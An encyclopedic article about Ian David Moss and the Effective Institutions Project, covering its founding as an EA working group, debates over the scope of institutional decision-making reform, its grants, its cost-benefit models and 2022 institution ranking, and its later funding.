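# Ian David Moss and the Effective Institutions Project

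## How a volunteer working group became the Effective Institutions Project

The Effective Institutions Project (EIP) is a small American nonprofit that researches powerful institutions, such as national governments and large companies, and advises donors on how to improve what those institutions do. Its chief executive is Ian David Moss, a long-time consultant to foundations. EIP grew out of a volunteer working group that Moss, Vicky Clayton and Laura Green announced in December 2020 on the EA Forum, an online discussion board for the effective altruism movement.

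Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and pursue the ways of doing the most good. Its members group the world's problems into "cause areas", such as global poverty, animal welfare or the safety of AI, and compare them by how much is at stake, how many people already work on them, and how much difference more work could make. Better decision-making in powerful institutions is hard to compare this way because it is mostly a means of addressing other problems. Much of EIP's early history consists of attempts to define what it covers.

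### Whittlestone's profile

The idea became a recognised cause in 2017, when 80,000 Hours, an EA nonprofit that gives career advice, published a profile of it by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, *Improving institutional decision-making*. Whittlestone (2017) argued that today's institutions look much like the ones that failed in the two world wars, while the worst outcomes they have to prevent are several orders of magnitude larger. People in the movement used the title's abbreviation, IIDM, as the name of the cause.

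*New problem profile*, 80,000 Hours' announcement of Whittlestone's work, opens with the US decision to invade Iraq in 2003. American intelligence agencies had called it "highly probable" that Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction. Policymakers took the phrase to mean near-certainty, although it could as easily have meant 70 or 80 per cent, and they did not consider what would follow if the estimate was wrong. 80,000 Hours also gave a rival explanation, that the government had already decided to invade and that this decision shaped the intelligence. Training in probability might fix an ambiguous phrase, but it would do little if the government had already made its decision.

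The general argument for the cause was that if key institutions made better decisions, they would handle many problems better at once, including problems nobody has noticed yet. It is less clear whether the field is short of people. The current version of 80,000 Hours' profile, *Improving decision making in key institutions*, estimates that roughly 100 to 1,000 people work full-time on the most promising interventions, but many more researchers and consultants work on decision-making in general. 80,000 Hours also concedes that people with a vested interest in how an institution makes decisions may resist reform.

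### The founders

Moss came to the cause from philanthropy. He had worked in grantmaking and consulting since 2004, and his employers and clients included the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, the Democracy Fund and the American Music Center, according to *Effective Institutions Project*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a site that tracks nonprofits and their donors. He has a bachelor's degree and an MBA from Yale. He had started a think tank and a self-governed research community before 2020, and by that year he was advising foundations, government agencies and large non-governmental organisations as an independent consultant. The Skoll Foundation's short biography, *Ian David Moss*, puts the grants and spending his work has guided at more than $250 million, though such figures usually come from the subject.

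That career explains what drew him to Whittlestone's framing. Moss wrote that over two decades he had seen the inside of dozens of mission-driven organisations. They had formal roles, career tracks and training for strategy, operations, evaluation and leadership, but he had found almost nothing similar for decision-making, which is part of all of these. Everyone assumed that people already knew how to make decisions.

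Moss started a Facebook group on IIDM in 2018, and it had nearly 900 members by the end of 2020. In 2019 he proposed an IIDM meetup for EA Global, the movement's conference series, and hosted it at the London conference with Tamara Borine and Sam Hilton. Moss and Borine kept meeting afterwards. In early 2020 the working group's organisers spoke one to one with about half a dozen EA leaders to gauge interest. In the middle of 2020 Borine recruited Clayton and Green, with whom she had already been talking. She then stepped back because of other commitments, leaving three people to run the group when it went public.

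Clayton was a data science manager at the What Works Centre for Children's Social Care, a British body, and knew impact evaluation, behavioural economics and decision science. She had also co-founded an accelerator for social ventures. Green had co-founded EA France and been its executive director, had studied political science and economics at Sciences Po, and was heading towards a career in European Union policy. The group had a consultant who knew foundations from the inside, an evaluator and a community organiser, but no academics, and it later lost one of its projects as a result.

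### The December 2020 plan

*Improving Institutional Decision-Making* (Moss, Clayton and Green, 2020) announced the working group on 28 December. It defined IIDM as work to improve how the most influential institutions make their weightiest decisions, in both technical quality and "EA alignment". Technical quality concerns how well a body reasons and acts, while EA alignment means, in practice, how far its aims serve human welfare in general.

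For technical quality the founders borrowed a framework from decision professionals, with six components:

- *Framing*: being clear about which decision needs making now.
- *Goals and values*: knowing what the decision should achieve and how to weigh competing goals.
- *Options*: generating possible actions and working out the advantages and drawbacks of each.
- *Information*: finding the evidence that could change the decision-makers' minds.
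- *Reasoning*: combining all of this into a coherent judgement.
- *Commitment*: making sure that the institution carries the decision out.

The founders added that real organisations are messier than this, and that many important decisions emerge within or between groups without anyone noticing that a decision is being made. So their list of possible improvements was wide, from more accurate forecasts to better political incentives and ways of selecting leaders.

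Whittlestone had written about "key institutions" without defining them. Moss, Clayton and Green proposed a first definition, under which a key institution is a centrally managed body of one or more people in a direct position to allocate disproportionate funds or to set rules, incentives and norms that affect many lives. They left open whether legislatures, which nobody manages centrally, should count. In March 2021 a reader posting as MichaelA pointed out that the word "direct" excluded think tanks, which influence policy without making it. Moss agreed that the definition neglected indirect influence and said that the group's ranking of institutions would account for it.

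The ranking was one of five projects that the founders planned for 2021. They also intended to review the evidence on what improves institutional decisions, write a research agenda, compile a directory of organisations and reading, and build up a community of people working on IIDM. They had chosen the five through a three-stage vote, partly to try formal decision methods on themselves. By the end of the year, they wanted to be able to recommend where work on IIDM could do the most good. When asked what might go wrong, Moss cited money, because he was a volunteer and would have to put his paying clients first.

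### Decisions or institutions?

Hilton, who posts on the EA Forum as weeatquince, had commented on a draft and welcomed the project, but he thought the founders focused too much on decision-making. Asking how people make good decisions, and then applying the answer to institutions, may lead to different recommendations than asking how to make institutions better. Hilton wanted the group to give equal weight to both approaches.

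Moss called the choice between improving institutions and improving their decisions "something of a false dichotomy". He argued that institutions affect the world through the sum of their decisions, so improving an institution improves its decisions, and vice versa. Even trying to improve an institution's reputation involves decisions about staff time, budgets and audiences.

Hilton did not find this useful. He said his own experience of working in government was the polar opposite of Moss's. There had been a fair amount of advice and plenty of tools for making decisions well, but no incentive to use them. Analysts did vast amounts of work on the options, and then a leader chose whatever would enrich themselves, a friend or a party donor. He favoured looking for answers from both directions for the time being, but if he had to bet, he expected work on decision-making to be the less fruitful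 of the two.

Moss's point is close to true by definition, so it settles little. If everything an institution does is a decision, the term excludes nothing, and a donor still has to choose between training forecasters and changing how a ministry appoints its head. The two men had also watched different kinds of organisation. Most of the staff at a charity or foundation may share a goal but lack a method for reaching it, whereas in Hilton's account of government, the people with the final say had other goals. Both descriptions could be accurate, but Hilton's experience is more relevant because the bodies that best fit the founders' definition of a key institution include many governments. In their defence, the founders had listed political incentives and the selection of leaders from the start.

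Other readers also questioned what IIDM covered. One, posting as rorty, asked whether it included only people who try to decide well and fail, or also people whose goals conflict. Clayton replied that the group did not know yet, and suggested that a good process can sometimes help people with different goals find a compromise. Another reader, sbehmer, had assumed from Whittlestone's profile that IIDM meant correcting cognitive biases within the existing political system and excluded reforms such as new voting methods. By March 2021 Clayton's view had shifted somewhat. She wrote that decision-making had first attracted her too, but that she now thought the cause also included how institutions are designed and how they interact.

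A reader called Locke made the bluntest version of Hilton's objection in June 2022. Locke had worked with a statistician during disputes over water data in California. The statistician belonged to Probability Management, an organisation that promoted training and shared tools for much the same reasons as the working group. Locke thought many decision-makers chose badly because of party and office politics, rather than a lack of tools or ideas, and asked Moss and colleagues for case studies of IIDM in practice. All of this evidence is anecdotal, including Moss's, and a few good case studies would have done more to settle the matter than another definition.

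In the spring of 2021, the group surveyed the EA community about the cause's scope. Clayton coordinated the survey, and 74 people answered. Among those who rated individual topics, 85 per cent considered institutional design and governance fully in scope, the highest share for any topic. Incentive design got 67 per cent and decision analysis 64. Only a quarter of respondents considered individual judgement and decision-making as a field fully in scope. These answers are much closer to Hilton's picture of the cause than to the one sbehmer had taken from Whittlestone. However, they show how people use the cause's label, not which interventions work.

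### Better at what?

A separate disagreement concerned the "EA alignment" half of the definition. Later in 2021 people in the movement began to distinguish value-neutral IIDM from value-oriented IIDM. Value-neutral work improves how an institution pursues its goals, whatever they are; a general forecasting tool is an example. Value-oriented work either tries to improve the goals themselves or helps only institutions whose goals are already good. A rough formula shows why the difference matters:

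benefit = value alignment × decision quality × other factors

The other factors include how much power the institution has. If an institution's aims are harmful, its value alignment is negative, and any gain in decision quality makes the result worse. A company that wants to open giant factory farms does more damage when it plans well. Moss thought this framing gave decision quality too much weight relative to resources. Denmark's government might make better decisions on average than the US government, he wrote, but it would be hard to argue that its decisions matter more.

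The founders' definition was value-oriented by this test, and it caused them trouble from two sides. Forty-three people commented on the definition in the survey, and a large majority of them disliked its reference to EA alignment. Their most common worry was that outsiders would distrust a group that set out to align institutions with its own ideology. Some thought IIDM should serve an institution's existing preferences, but the group's first funder was worried about that kind of neutral help.

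### Money from the EA Infrastructure Fund

The EA Infrastructure Fund pools donations and makes grants to projects that support the EA movement. The working group asked it for $70,000, mostly to pay for Moss's time, and received $20,417 in the round that the fund paid out in April 2021. The money let Moss work part-time for three to four months, mainly on a framework for identifying the world's key institutions. In the fund's unusually detailed report on the round, *May 2021* (2021), fund manager Max Daniel explained why the group received so much less than it had requested.

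Daniel thought the group had to clear a high bar because it was building a field early. It was already good at attracting interest, with more than 220 people in its Slack workspace, and he worried that it might attract talent and money and then misdirect them. Even if it did fairly well, it could crowd out better projects that someone else would have started later. The group had published little that he could judge it by, which he thought was largely because it relied on volunteers. He also sensed a cultural gap between the fund's managers and the people most interested in institutions, who drew on different ideas and had different networks. When the fund asked around, most people who knew the group's work well were positive, and the sceptics tended to know it less well, but the answers did not resolve his main doubts.

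Daniel's deeper reservation was about the cause. He suspected that in many cases "literally no one in the world" could say whether improving a given institution's decisions would do good or harm. He asked what would happen if the US Department of Defense got better at forecasting progress in AI, or if the UN Development Programme had less bureaucracy. He worried that people would fall back on familiar tools such as forecasting and nudging, which mainly help an institution reach its existing goals. The progress he had seen in AI policy came from people who worked on it full-time and built specialised knowledge and contacts, and he wanted others to do the same for biosecurity, nuclear security or development aid. He was "tentatively skeptical" of a broad strategy for improving institutions.

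He still recommended the grant, partly because these doubts also made him less confident in his own judgement. He reasoned that turning down a good team would also be a mistake, and that a small grant would give the group a chance to prove itself. He praised its leaders for seeking out and using feedback, thought their strengths complemented one another, and had heard a very positive account of Moss's work identifying COVID-19 donation opportunities in 2020.

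The fund made a second grant within the year. Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues reported in *May-August 2021* (2021) that the grant provided $25,000 for five months of work, mainly so that Moss and a team of volunteers could use the finished framework to list key institutions. Daniel still thought the field needed stronger strategic foundations before it could make good use of large sums.

The two grants total $45,417, which matches the "over $45,000" on the EA Forum's topic page *Effective Institutions Project*, last edited in July 2022. InfluenceWatch reports $95,000 for 2021, a figure the fund's two reports do not support. However, Daniel and colleagues mentioned about $2 million in grants to various recipients since September 2021 that they had not yet itemised, so EIP may have received a later grant.

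### A new name, and what became of the plan

On 2 January 2021 Moss wrote that the name "improving institutional decision-making" (IIDM) would stay for the time being. It had its critics, but every alternative had faults too. The fund's first report, posted on the EA Forum on 3 June, listed the group as a grantee under a new name, the Effective Institutions Project. Clayton used the new name when she published the survey results on 26 June, though the cause was still called IIDM.

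The EA Forum's list of posts about the group contains no announcement of the change, so the reasons have to be inferred from earlier discussion. Hilton had suggested "good governance" or "institutional reform" as easier to understand, and sbehmer had proposed "improving institutions" as the wider heading. The founders had admitted that hardly anyone outside EA used the term IIDM. The new name is shorter, drops "decision-making" and keeps "institutions", the part of the old name that Hilton had wanted to hear more about.

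The group completed only part of its 2021 plan. Moss finished the framework for ranking institutions and published it in August 2021. The ranking appeared in March 2022, as part of a wider study of opportunities for institutional reform, about three months after the founders had hoped to be making recommendations. The group dropped the research agenda in June 2021, explaining that nobody on the core team was an academic and that the agenda had scored poorly in the survey compared with the other projects. But the agenda had the same median score as the ranking framework, and more people gave it top marks (35 per cent against 25), so the lack of an academic was probably the deciding reason.

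Respondents wanted the review of evidence most, and it was the only activity to which the median respondent gave full marks. Much of that work passed to outsiders. The EA Infrastructure Fund made a separate grant of $29,226 to the Australian Catholic University and READI Research, a group that collaborated with EIP, for a systematic review of existing systematic reviews. Michael Noetel was to lead it, and a research assistant was to do most of the work. Daniel and colleagues still described the review as a future project when they reported the grant. The directory was under construction in August 2021. The EA Forum's list, which runs to April 2023, has no post presenting the review or the directory as finished. The community work had no natural end point, and part of the second grant paid to keep the discussion spaces open.

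## How the project ranks institutions and chooses grants

The Effective Institutions Project (EIP) based both its ranking of institutions and its grantmaking on the framework that Moss finished in the summer of 2021. EIP published it on 23 August 2021 as *Improving Institutional Decision-Making: Which Institutions?*. The framework gives two ways to estimate how much good reformers could do. The specific-strategy model estimates the value of one plan to change one institution, such as a campaign that wants a grant. The generic-strategy model compares many institutions before anyone has a plan for them. EIP also widened its definition of a key institution to any organisation whose actions significantly influence many lives, dropping the word "direct", which MichaelA had objected to.

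### What counts as a better decision

The framework kept both parts of the founders' definition, technical competence and good aims, but described good aims as altruism rather than "EA alignment". An institution becomes more altruistic when it considers everyone its decisions affect, not only its most powerful or visible stakeholders. However, considering more people's interests does not always make an institution more altruistic. EIP gives the example of a charity that defends an oppressed group, which would hardly become more altruistic by also representing the oppressors.

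Because luck affects how decisions turn out, EIP judges an institution's competence by how it makes decisions rather than by their results. It adapted four criteria from a framework that the consultancy Strategic Decisions Group developed with the decision analyst Ronald Howard in the 1980s. Two of them, promising options and accurate judgements, resemble components on the founders' 2020 list. The other two are that people in the institution pursue its stated goals, and that it gives decisions time and attention in proportion to their consequences.

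The criterion about goals covers Hilton's objection. If officials care more about staying in power than about their agency's mission, EIP suggests treating power as the agency's real goal. It warns against making such institutions more competent. Its possible remedies include anti-corruption measures and advocacy campaigns as well as training and prediction markets.

Rethink Priorities' *Disentangling Improving Institutional Decision-Making*, an outside review of the cause, makes the related criticism that people who promote general decision tools should explain more explicitly how the tools will do good. The review argues that developing such tools, like other value-neutral work, typically has a less clear path to impact than value-oriented work.

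### Valuing one plan: the Zürich aid vote

EIP measures near-term benefits in wellbeing-adjusted life years, or WELLBYs. One WELLBY is a one-point gain on a 0-to-10 scale of life satisfaction for one person for one year. EIP measures long-term benefits by the reduction in existential risk, which is the risk of events that would permanently and drastically reduce the value of the future, such as human extinction. It keeps the two measures separate because converting one into the other would mean taking sides in philosophical disputes, such as whether a small population with excellent lives is better than a huge one with mediocre lives.

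The specific-strategy model has three parts:

value per dollar = (opportunity − risk) ÷ cost

Opportunity depends on how much good the change would do, how long it would last, and how much the funder's involvement raises the chance of success. Users can add side effects, such as lessons for similar campaigns, if these are unusually plausible. Risk covers only active harm, since opportunity already accounts for the chance of failure. For example, the funder might weaken a campaign by joining it, crowd out a better one, or make reform harder elsewhere. A successful reform might also help an institution serve its own members in ways that harm everyone else. Cost covers only what the funder would spend, including staff time.

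EIP tested the model on a real campaign. In 2016 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) launched a ballot initiative to increase Zürich's development aid and direct more of it to cost-effective programmes. A modified version passed in November 2019 with 70 per cent of the vote. It roughly doubled the aid budget, to about $8 million a year, and required the city to take research on cost-effectiveness into account. EIP used these estimates:

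| Input | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Benefit per year if the initiative passes | 700 to 25,000 WELLBYs |
| How long the change lasts | 25 to 80 years |
| Chance of success with EAF's involvement | 9 per cent (about zero without it) |
| Benefit from two Swiss campaigns it inspired | 4 to 1,500 WELLBYs |
| Total expected benefit | 40 to 20,000 WELLBYs |
| Possible harm | 0 to 80 WELLBYs |
| Cost | $100,000 planned, nearly $220,000 in the end |

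EIP based the yearly benefit on published estimates of how much cash transfers and malaria prevention improve wellbeing, which it adjusted because the city would not always fund programmes that good. The only harm it quantified was the risk that a badly run campaign would deter later ones in other Swiss cities.

To handle the uncertainty, EIP entered ranges and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with values drawn at random from each range. EIP estimated that the campaign would produce 40 to 10,000 WELLBYs per $100,000. The median was 1,600, compared with 400 for cash transfers to poor households and 4,000 for malaria prevention. However, the campaign's range contained the full ranges for both alternatives, so a donor could not confidently rank the three.

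The result also mixes forecast with hindsight. EIP presents the result as the benefit the campaign produced, but calculated it by multiplying that benefit by the 9 per cent chance of success that EAF had estimated before the vote. Since the campaign won, an after-the-fact estimate would be about eleven times larger. The 9 per cent is the right figure for someone deciding whether to fund a similar campaign. But EIP chose this example after the victory, so it does not show that the model can predict which campaigns will succeed.

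### Comparing institutions without a plan

The generic-strategy model starts with an institution's importance. In the near-term version, users estimate the difference in WELLBYs between the institution's plausible best and worst performance in a typical year and in an extreme year. For the US military, an extreme year might be one with a nuclear conflict. Users also estimate how many of the next ten years will be extreme.

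Next, they place the institution on a scale from 0 (its worst possible performance) to 100 (its best). They give it one score for its expected performance without special efforts at reform, and another for its performance after a massive, well-designed but realistic ten-year effort. Finally, they subtract the share of the improvement that other reformers would achieve anyway. The calculation amounts to:

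upside = [T × (10 − n) + E × n] × (reformed score − default score) ÷ 100 × (1 − s)

T and E are the WELLBYs at stake in a typical year and an extreme year, n is the expected number of extreme years, and s is the share that others would achieve.

The long-term version works similarly. Users estimate the probability of each existential catastrophe over the next century, how much of that risk the institution could influence, how much reform would reduce the institution's contribution, and how much of that reduction would happen anyway. EIP's example was the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had to make fast decisions with poor information during the COVID-19 pandemic. Published estimates of existential risk from pandemics ranged from 0.0002 to 3 per cent, and EIP guessed that the FDA could influence between 0.1 and 5 per cent of that risk. After adding food crises and other dangers,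 EIP put the FDA's chance of determining humanity's future at no more than about 1 in 600, and more plausibly 1 in 10,000. It then assumed that reform could remove 60 per cent of the FDA's contribution and that half of that reduction would happen anyway.

This gave an upper limit of about 0.05 percentage points of existential risk, with a likelier range of 0.0001 to 0.001. But applying the same two steps to the "more plausible" figure of 1 in 10,000 gives 0.003 percentage points, three times the top of that range. EIP called the example a back-of-the-envelope calculation and did not simulate it. Moss said most of the work had gone into learning what the FDA might do in a catastrophe, rather than into the numbers.

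The generic model leaves out the risk of accidental harm, because that risk depends on the plan for reforming an institution. EIP therefore treats the model's results as upper limits. It recommends using the generic model to find promising institutions, and then the specific-strategy model to look for good plans to reform them.

### The 2022 ranking

EIP followed this advice in *A Landscape Analysis of Institutional Improvement Opportunities*, published on 21 March 2022. The team first compiled 1,207 institutions from lists of large companies, foundations, universities and government bodies. It also identified the institutions whose people had served most often on 55 global commissions between 2016 and 2021, and asked 92 experts to name the world's most powerful institutions. Thirty replied, including Luke Muehlhauser of the EA funder Open Philanthropy and Roya Rahmani, a former Afghan ambassador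 to the United States. About a third of the respondents had some connection to EA or longtermist circles.

An institution made the short list if at least two experts had nominated it or it had links to at least four commissions. The team added a few others on its own judgement, for a total of 77. It had time to write three- to five-page profiles of 41 of them, including every institution in its top priority tier. Each profile covered how the institution worked, what it could do in typical and extreme years, and how open it was to change. The team then used a model with more than 1,700 variables to estimate what a well-planned $100 million programme could achieve at each institution.

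Seven institutions made the top ten on both measures, and three more made each list on one measure only:

| Both lists | Ten-year wellbeing list only | Hundred-year existential risk list only |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Google | Alphabet |
| Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party | State Council of China | European Union |
| DeepMind | World Health Organization | US Congress |
| Meta | | |
| OpenAI | | |
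| Executive Office of the US President | | |
| US National Security Council | | |

The article's summary names only six institutions common to both lists because it discusses the Chinese ones separately. EIP thought Chinese citizens and organisations were best placed to work with the Politburo and the State Council. Several entries overlap: Alphabet owns Google and DeepMind, the National Security Council is part of the Executive Office, and the State Council carries out the party's objectives. The 13 names therefore represent about nine separate centres of power. EIP tried to avoid double counting by crediting a parent body only for its direct influence over the smaller one, such as choosing its leader.

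On both measures, the top ten accounted for about 70 per cent of the potential benefit across the 41 institutions. EIP concluded that opportunities were concentrated in a few places. Hilton doubted this because the experts had named powerful institutions and the model covered only those already considered powerful. He suggested adding some obscure ones, such as the unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, and comparing what $100 million could do there. Moss replied that he would be surprised if the top ten's share fell below 55 per cent for all 77 institutions, but he said his confidence in the general claim was "moderately low" and called it a working hypothesis. Extending the model to the other 36 would not have answered Hilton's objection, since they came from the same search.

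The agreement between the two lists is also weaker evidence than it looks. The ten-year measure included extreme years, some with existential catastrophes, and gave institutions credit for preparing for such events. EIP acknowledged that this explained some of the overlap. Even on its lower estimates, the US presidency, Google, Meta and the Politburo ranked near the top. When EIP left out extreme scenarios, the African Union scored highly, because 1.3 billion people live in Africa and the institution is still taking shape.

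AI companies ranked as high as they did on the hundred-year list in large part because EIP took its risk figures from a database compiled by Michael Aird, in which estimates for AI were generally much higher than for other dangers. EIP warned that its results would be skewed if the database included too many researchers who were unusually pessimistic about AI. The World Health Organization missed the list because the same database gave pandemics a much lower existential risk. OpenAI and DeepMind also benefited on the ten-year list because EIP expected people to use their technology widely within the decade.

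### Power or openness to change?

Some readers thought the ranking mostly measured power. One, who worked in AI governance, pointed to Meta. EIP had written in its profile of the company that Meta's leaders had largely not changed course under pressure from employees and regulators, yet Meta made both lists. Moss answered that the model accounted for how hard each institution was to influence, and that it treated large bureaucracies as harder unless there was evidence to the contrary. He added that people in EA might have better access than the reader supposed; he shared seven LinkedIn contacts with the US president's chief of staff.

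Shared contacts are weak evidence of influence, and the comparison with the expert survey supports the critics. EIP asked the experts only about power, yet eight of the top 13 institutions were also among those the experts named most often. EIP concluded that reformers should start with the most powerful institutions, but the overlap could equally mean that the estimates of openness to change varied too little, or were too uncertain, to affect the ranking much.

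Those estimates rested on thin research. For 24 of the 41 profiles, the author had no special knowledge of the institution and relied on desk research. The other 17 had a knowledgeable author, an outside reviewer or both, but none met EIP's highest standard of review by several outside experts. The whole project took 250 to 300 hours, so the team spent at most about seven hours on each profile on average.

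EIP's estimates of the benefits of reform are more doubtful than its ranking of institutions. It estimated that successfully reforming the top ten could be worth up to 7 billion WELLBYs over ten years, equivalent to saving about 30 million lives. It also put the chance of civilisation suffering a permanent disaster this century at about 8 per cent, and thought reforming all 41 institutions could reduce that by up to 1.2 percentage points. One reader could not tell how much spending these estimates assumed, and found two possible interpretations whose costs differed a hundredfold. Moss confirmed the lower one, a single commitment of $100 million per institution. That implies a reduction in existential risk of about one percentage point per billion dollars, which the reader called "quite optimistic". Moss said the team had paid less attention to absolute figures than to comparisons between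 institutions, and that people should take the figures with a "super-extra-giant grain of salt".

The reader could raise this problem because Moss had released the model. At first he offered it only on request because he worried that people would share it without the article's explanation, but he changed his mind when several readers asked to see it. He had considered dropping the model and publishing only the survey, but kept it because changing the assumptions had shown him which results were robust. EIP recommended studying the listed institutions in more depth, rather than starting to reform them, and planned a second, more rigorous ranking for the winter of 2022–23.

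### Four ways to change an institution

The landscape analysis also grouped existing reform work by its theory of change, meaning the chain of steps by which a project is supposed to produce its result. EIP distinguished four types:

- **Issue-centred** work pursues one cause, such as nuclear security, across many institutions. Its practitioners know the policy details, but officials may see them as representing a narrow interest.
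- **Audience-centred** work concentrates on one institution or a group of similar ones, such as the policymakers of one country. It can build great influence there but has little elsewhere.
- **Intervention-centred** work promotes one tool or reform, such as forecasting or a new voting method, wherever institutions will adopt it. Demand from clients may shape it more than potential impact does, and the tool may not fix an institution's main problem. The 2022 analysis called this type "product-centered".
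- **System-centred** work looks across issues, institutions and tools for the best opportunities, and strengthens or coordinates the people already working on them.

EIP saw itself as system-centred and thought the approach had few precedents, if any. When readers asked how anyone would influence Amazon or the White House, Moss said ideas for particular institutions would come later. He expected EIP to run few programmes itself and to direct money, job-seekers and expert contacts towards other people's projects. The article offered four speculative ideas, including a cross-party group on existential risk in the US Congress and better education about AI safety for Alphabet's board, but none for Amazon, Meta or OpenAI.

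### The Innovation Fund

EIP announced a small grantmaking fund on 19 December 2022, according to the EA Forum's list of posts. *Introducing the Effective Institutions Project Innovation Fund* describes it as a pilot paid for by SoGive Grants and a private donor. EIP would also recommend projects to other funders, because it expected the best ones it found to need far more money than the fund had. The fund's only firm requirement was that a project eventually lead an important institution to act differently.

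EIP did not hold an open call because it was still building its systems and had little staff time. Instead, it asked other funders for proposals they had seen, consulted its advisers, searched databases of past grants and looked for candidates through its own research on institutions. After an initial screening, it wrote preliminary evaluations of selected projects, often interviewing the applicants. Each evaluation covered the applicant's strategy, what a grant would pay for, how much difference it would make, and the main risks and uncertainties. The most promising projects then received a formal evaluation, with a rough estimate of costs and benefits from the specific-strategy model. By the launch, EIP had found nearly 200 opportunities and completed preliminary evaluations of 45.

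EIP used two tests to choose among projects. A project had to be "big if true", meaning its success would matter a great deal to the world. It also needed a legible theory of change, a clear account of how the work would alter an institution's behaviour. EIP gave the example of an industry whose companies fail to cooperate. Paying postdoctoral researchers to write articles about the problem would do poorly on this second test. Bringing the companies together to agree on a solution, using a negotiation method that had worked elsewhere, would do better. A clear plan is easier to check but may still be unlikely to work. The test may also disadvantage slower efforts to change an institution's culture, although EIP said it was open to those too.

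For its first round, EIP was most interested in audience-centred projects aimed at the institutions in its ranking. It planned to recommend roughly equal numbers of EA, EA-adjacent and non-EA projects, and a balance of near-term and long-term ones. EIP thought few other organisations knew both EA and mainstream philanthropy well enough to find projects that one side's funders had missed. It also favoured new, small or obscure projects, since better-known ones might raise the money without its help. EIP planned to be slightly risk-averse at first, even though "big if true" favours long shots, so that it could test its judgement of risk before funding anything riskier.

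EIP said it would use its cost-benefit estimates mainly to test whether its assumptions about a project were logically consistent, which is sensible when the figures are as uncertain as those for Zürich. But this means EIP chooses grants mostly by judgement, and outsiders can assess that judgement only if they know which grants it chose and what happened next.

By default, EIP respects grantees' wishes about publicity, and it said it might publish only some of its recommendations. This is reasonable, because attention could ruin a project in a sensitive political setting. But outsiders then cannot work out how often its recommendations succeed, check whether it kept to its planned balance, or find mistakes like the ambiguity in the 2022 model. Publishing only the safe recommendations would not solve this, since the riskiest projects probably most need outside review. The EA Infrastructure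 Fund, by contrast, had published its doubts about EIP in detail.

EIP aimed to make its decisions by the end of January 2023. The EA Forum's list, which runs to April of that year, has no announcement of the results, and EIP's donation page for the fund, *EIP Innovation Fund*, names no grantees. Grantable's *Effective Institutions Project Inc*, a summary of its tax filings for 2023 and 2024, lists two grants, both from 2024 and both for AI governance. The consultancy Third Plateau received $25,000 for a research project, and Rethink Priorities received $17,000. The summary does not link either grant to the Innovation Fund, and it would not include money that donors gave directly to projects on EIP's advice.

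## Staff, funding and yearly results

The two grants in EIP's 2024 tax filing total $42,000, far less than EIP had begun to raise for itself. Its revenue was about $435,000 in 2023 and $1.7 million in 2024, according to Grantable's summary of the filings. In 2021, it was a volunteer group funded by small start-up grants.

### The first paid jobs

Moss (April 2022) called the team "bootstrapped" in *The Effective Institutions Project is hiring*. Besides the survey and the research on institutions, the group had run a five-week mini-course with a reading group. It now had two larger backers: the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, a big Californian grantmaker, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

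With their support, Moss advertised for a full-time operations and community manager. He also wanted one full-time summer intern or fellow, or up to three part-time ones, at $15 or $25 an hour depending on experience. He was assembling a panel of scholars, who would each work 20 to 30 hours over six to eight months for an honorarium. They would review EIP's profiles of institutions, watch for changes at the top-ranked ones and help estimate things like how many people an institution's decisions affect in a typical year. Such a panel could have made up for the thin research behind the 2022 ranking.

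EIP was still makeshift. Its job description was a Google document, and a reader, JalexStark, advised Moss to move it to a proper web page to get past people's "is this a real / trustworthy organization" filters.

Moss intended to publish EIP's first concrete recommendations, on funding and careers, by the end of 2022. EIP missed that deadline for the funding recommendations, as it was still evaluating projects when it announced the Innovation Fund that December. In a call for fellows to start in 2023, EIP listed its work in 2022 as research on important institutions, a network of expert advisers, relationships with "dozens of funders and talent partners" and the new fund.

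### A charity of its own

Until 2023 EIP relied on a fiscal sponsor, the Nine Muses Foundation. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and manages money for a project without charitable status. InfluenceWatch's *Effective Institutions Project (EIP)* reports that Packard's 2022 grant of $300,000 over 18 months went through Nine Muses. InfluenceWatch is a partisan watchdog, but it cites Packard's own grants database for the figure.

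EIP's first tax filing under its own name covers 2023. The donation site Every.org lists EIP, with its own tax number, as a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, an American tax status that lets donors deduct their gifts. The same page describes EIP as "hosted at Nine Muses Foundation", which is probably left over from the earlier arrangement. Independence made EIP's finances easier to follow, because a separate charity of its size has to file its own accounts instead of having its income and spending combined with a sponsor's.

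It also meant that EIP needed a board. The job advertisement *Managing Director* (Effective Institutions Project, 2025) lists the recruitment of EIP's founding directors among its achievements. It describes them as current and former leaders of some of the world's largest private foundations and most important institutions, but does not name them.

Moss ran the new charity as executive director and later took the title of chief executive, which appears in his Skoll Foundation biography. In March 2023 he and a user called redbermejo advertised for someone to run the organisation alongside him. *COO/Chief of Staff for the Effective Institutions Project* (2023) offered two versions of the post. A chief of staff would start at $75,000 a year, and a chief operating officer, who needed a record of growing successful organisations, would earn $100,000 to $140,000. Either would find new donors, manage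 staff and handle the business side of what EIP called a "small team". EIP also advertised for a research manager to design and oversee its studies and organise its accumulated knowledge.

EIP named neither Clayton nor Green, the other two founders, in its job notices of April 2022, March 2023 or March 2025, and InfluenceWatch credits Moss alone with founding the organisation. Either of them may have had an informal role, but by 2023 Moss was the only one of the three publicly running EIP.

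In the March 2023 advertisement, EIP also said it thought that within a few years its research could inform tens to hundreds of millions of dollars in spending, and the career decisions of between a hundred and the low thousands of people. It hoped that better-placed money and people would then make institutions more likely to act well, for instance by preparing for global crises or expanding anti-poverty programmes. EIP can count the donors it advises and the dollars they give, and most of the results it later reported were of this kind. It is much harder to find out whether a ministry or a company then behaved differently.

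### Who pays for EIP

EIP's income roughly quadrupled in 2024, and several foundations contributed. The Hewlett Foundation awarded $350,000 in April. The Packard Foundation gave $150,000 that year and again in 2025. The EA funder Open Philanthropy recommended $400,000 for work on AI governance, meaning the laws, policies and company practices that shape how AI is built and used. That money was for fundraising as well as research.

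The Survival and Flourishing Fund recruits evaluators, who estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant. Tallinn decides how far to trust each evaluator, and a computer program turns these judgements into grants. Some applicants get a quick advance, called a speculation grant, before the evaluators finish. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists an advance of $210,000 for EIP and a final recommendation of $145,000. The fund does not add the two together. When an advance exceeds the recommendation, the applicant has received more than the evaluators would have given it.

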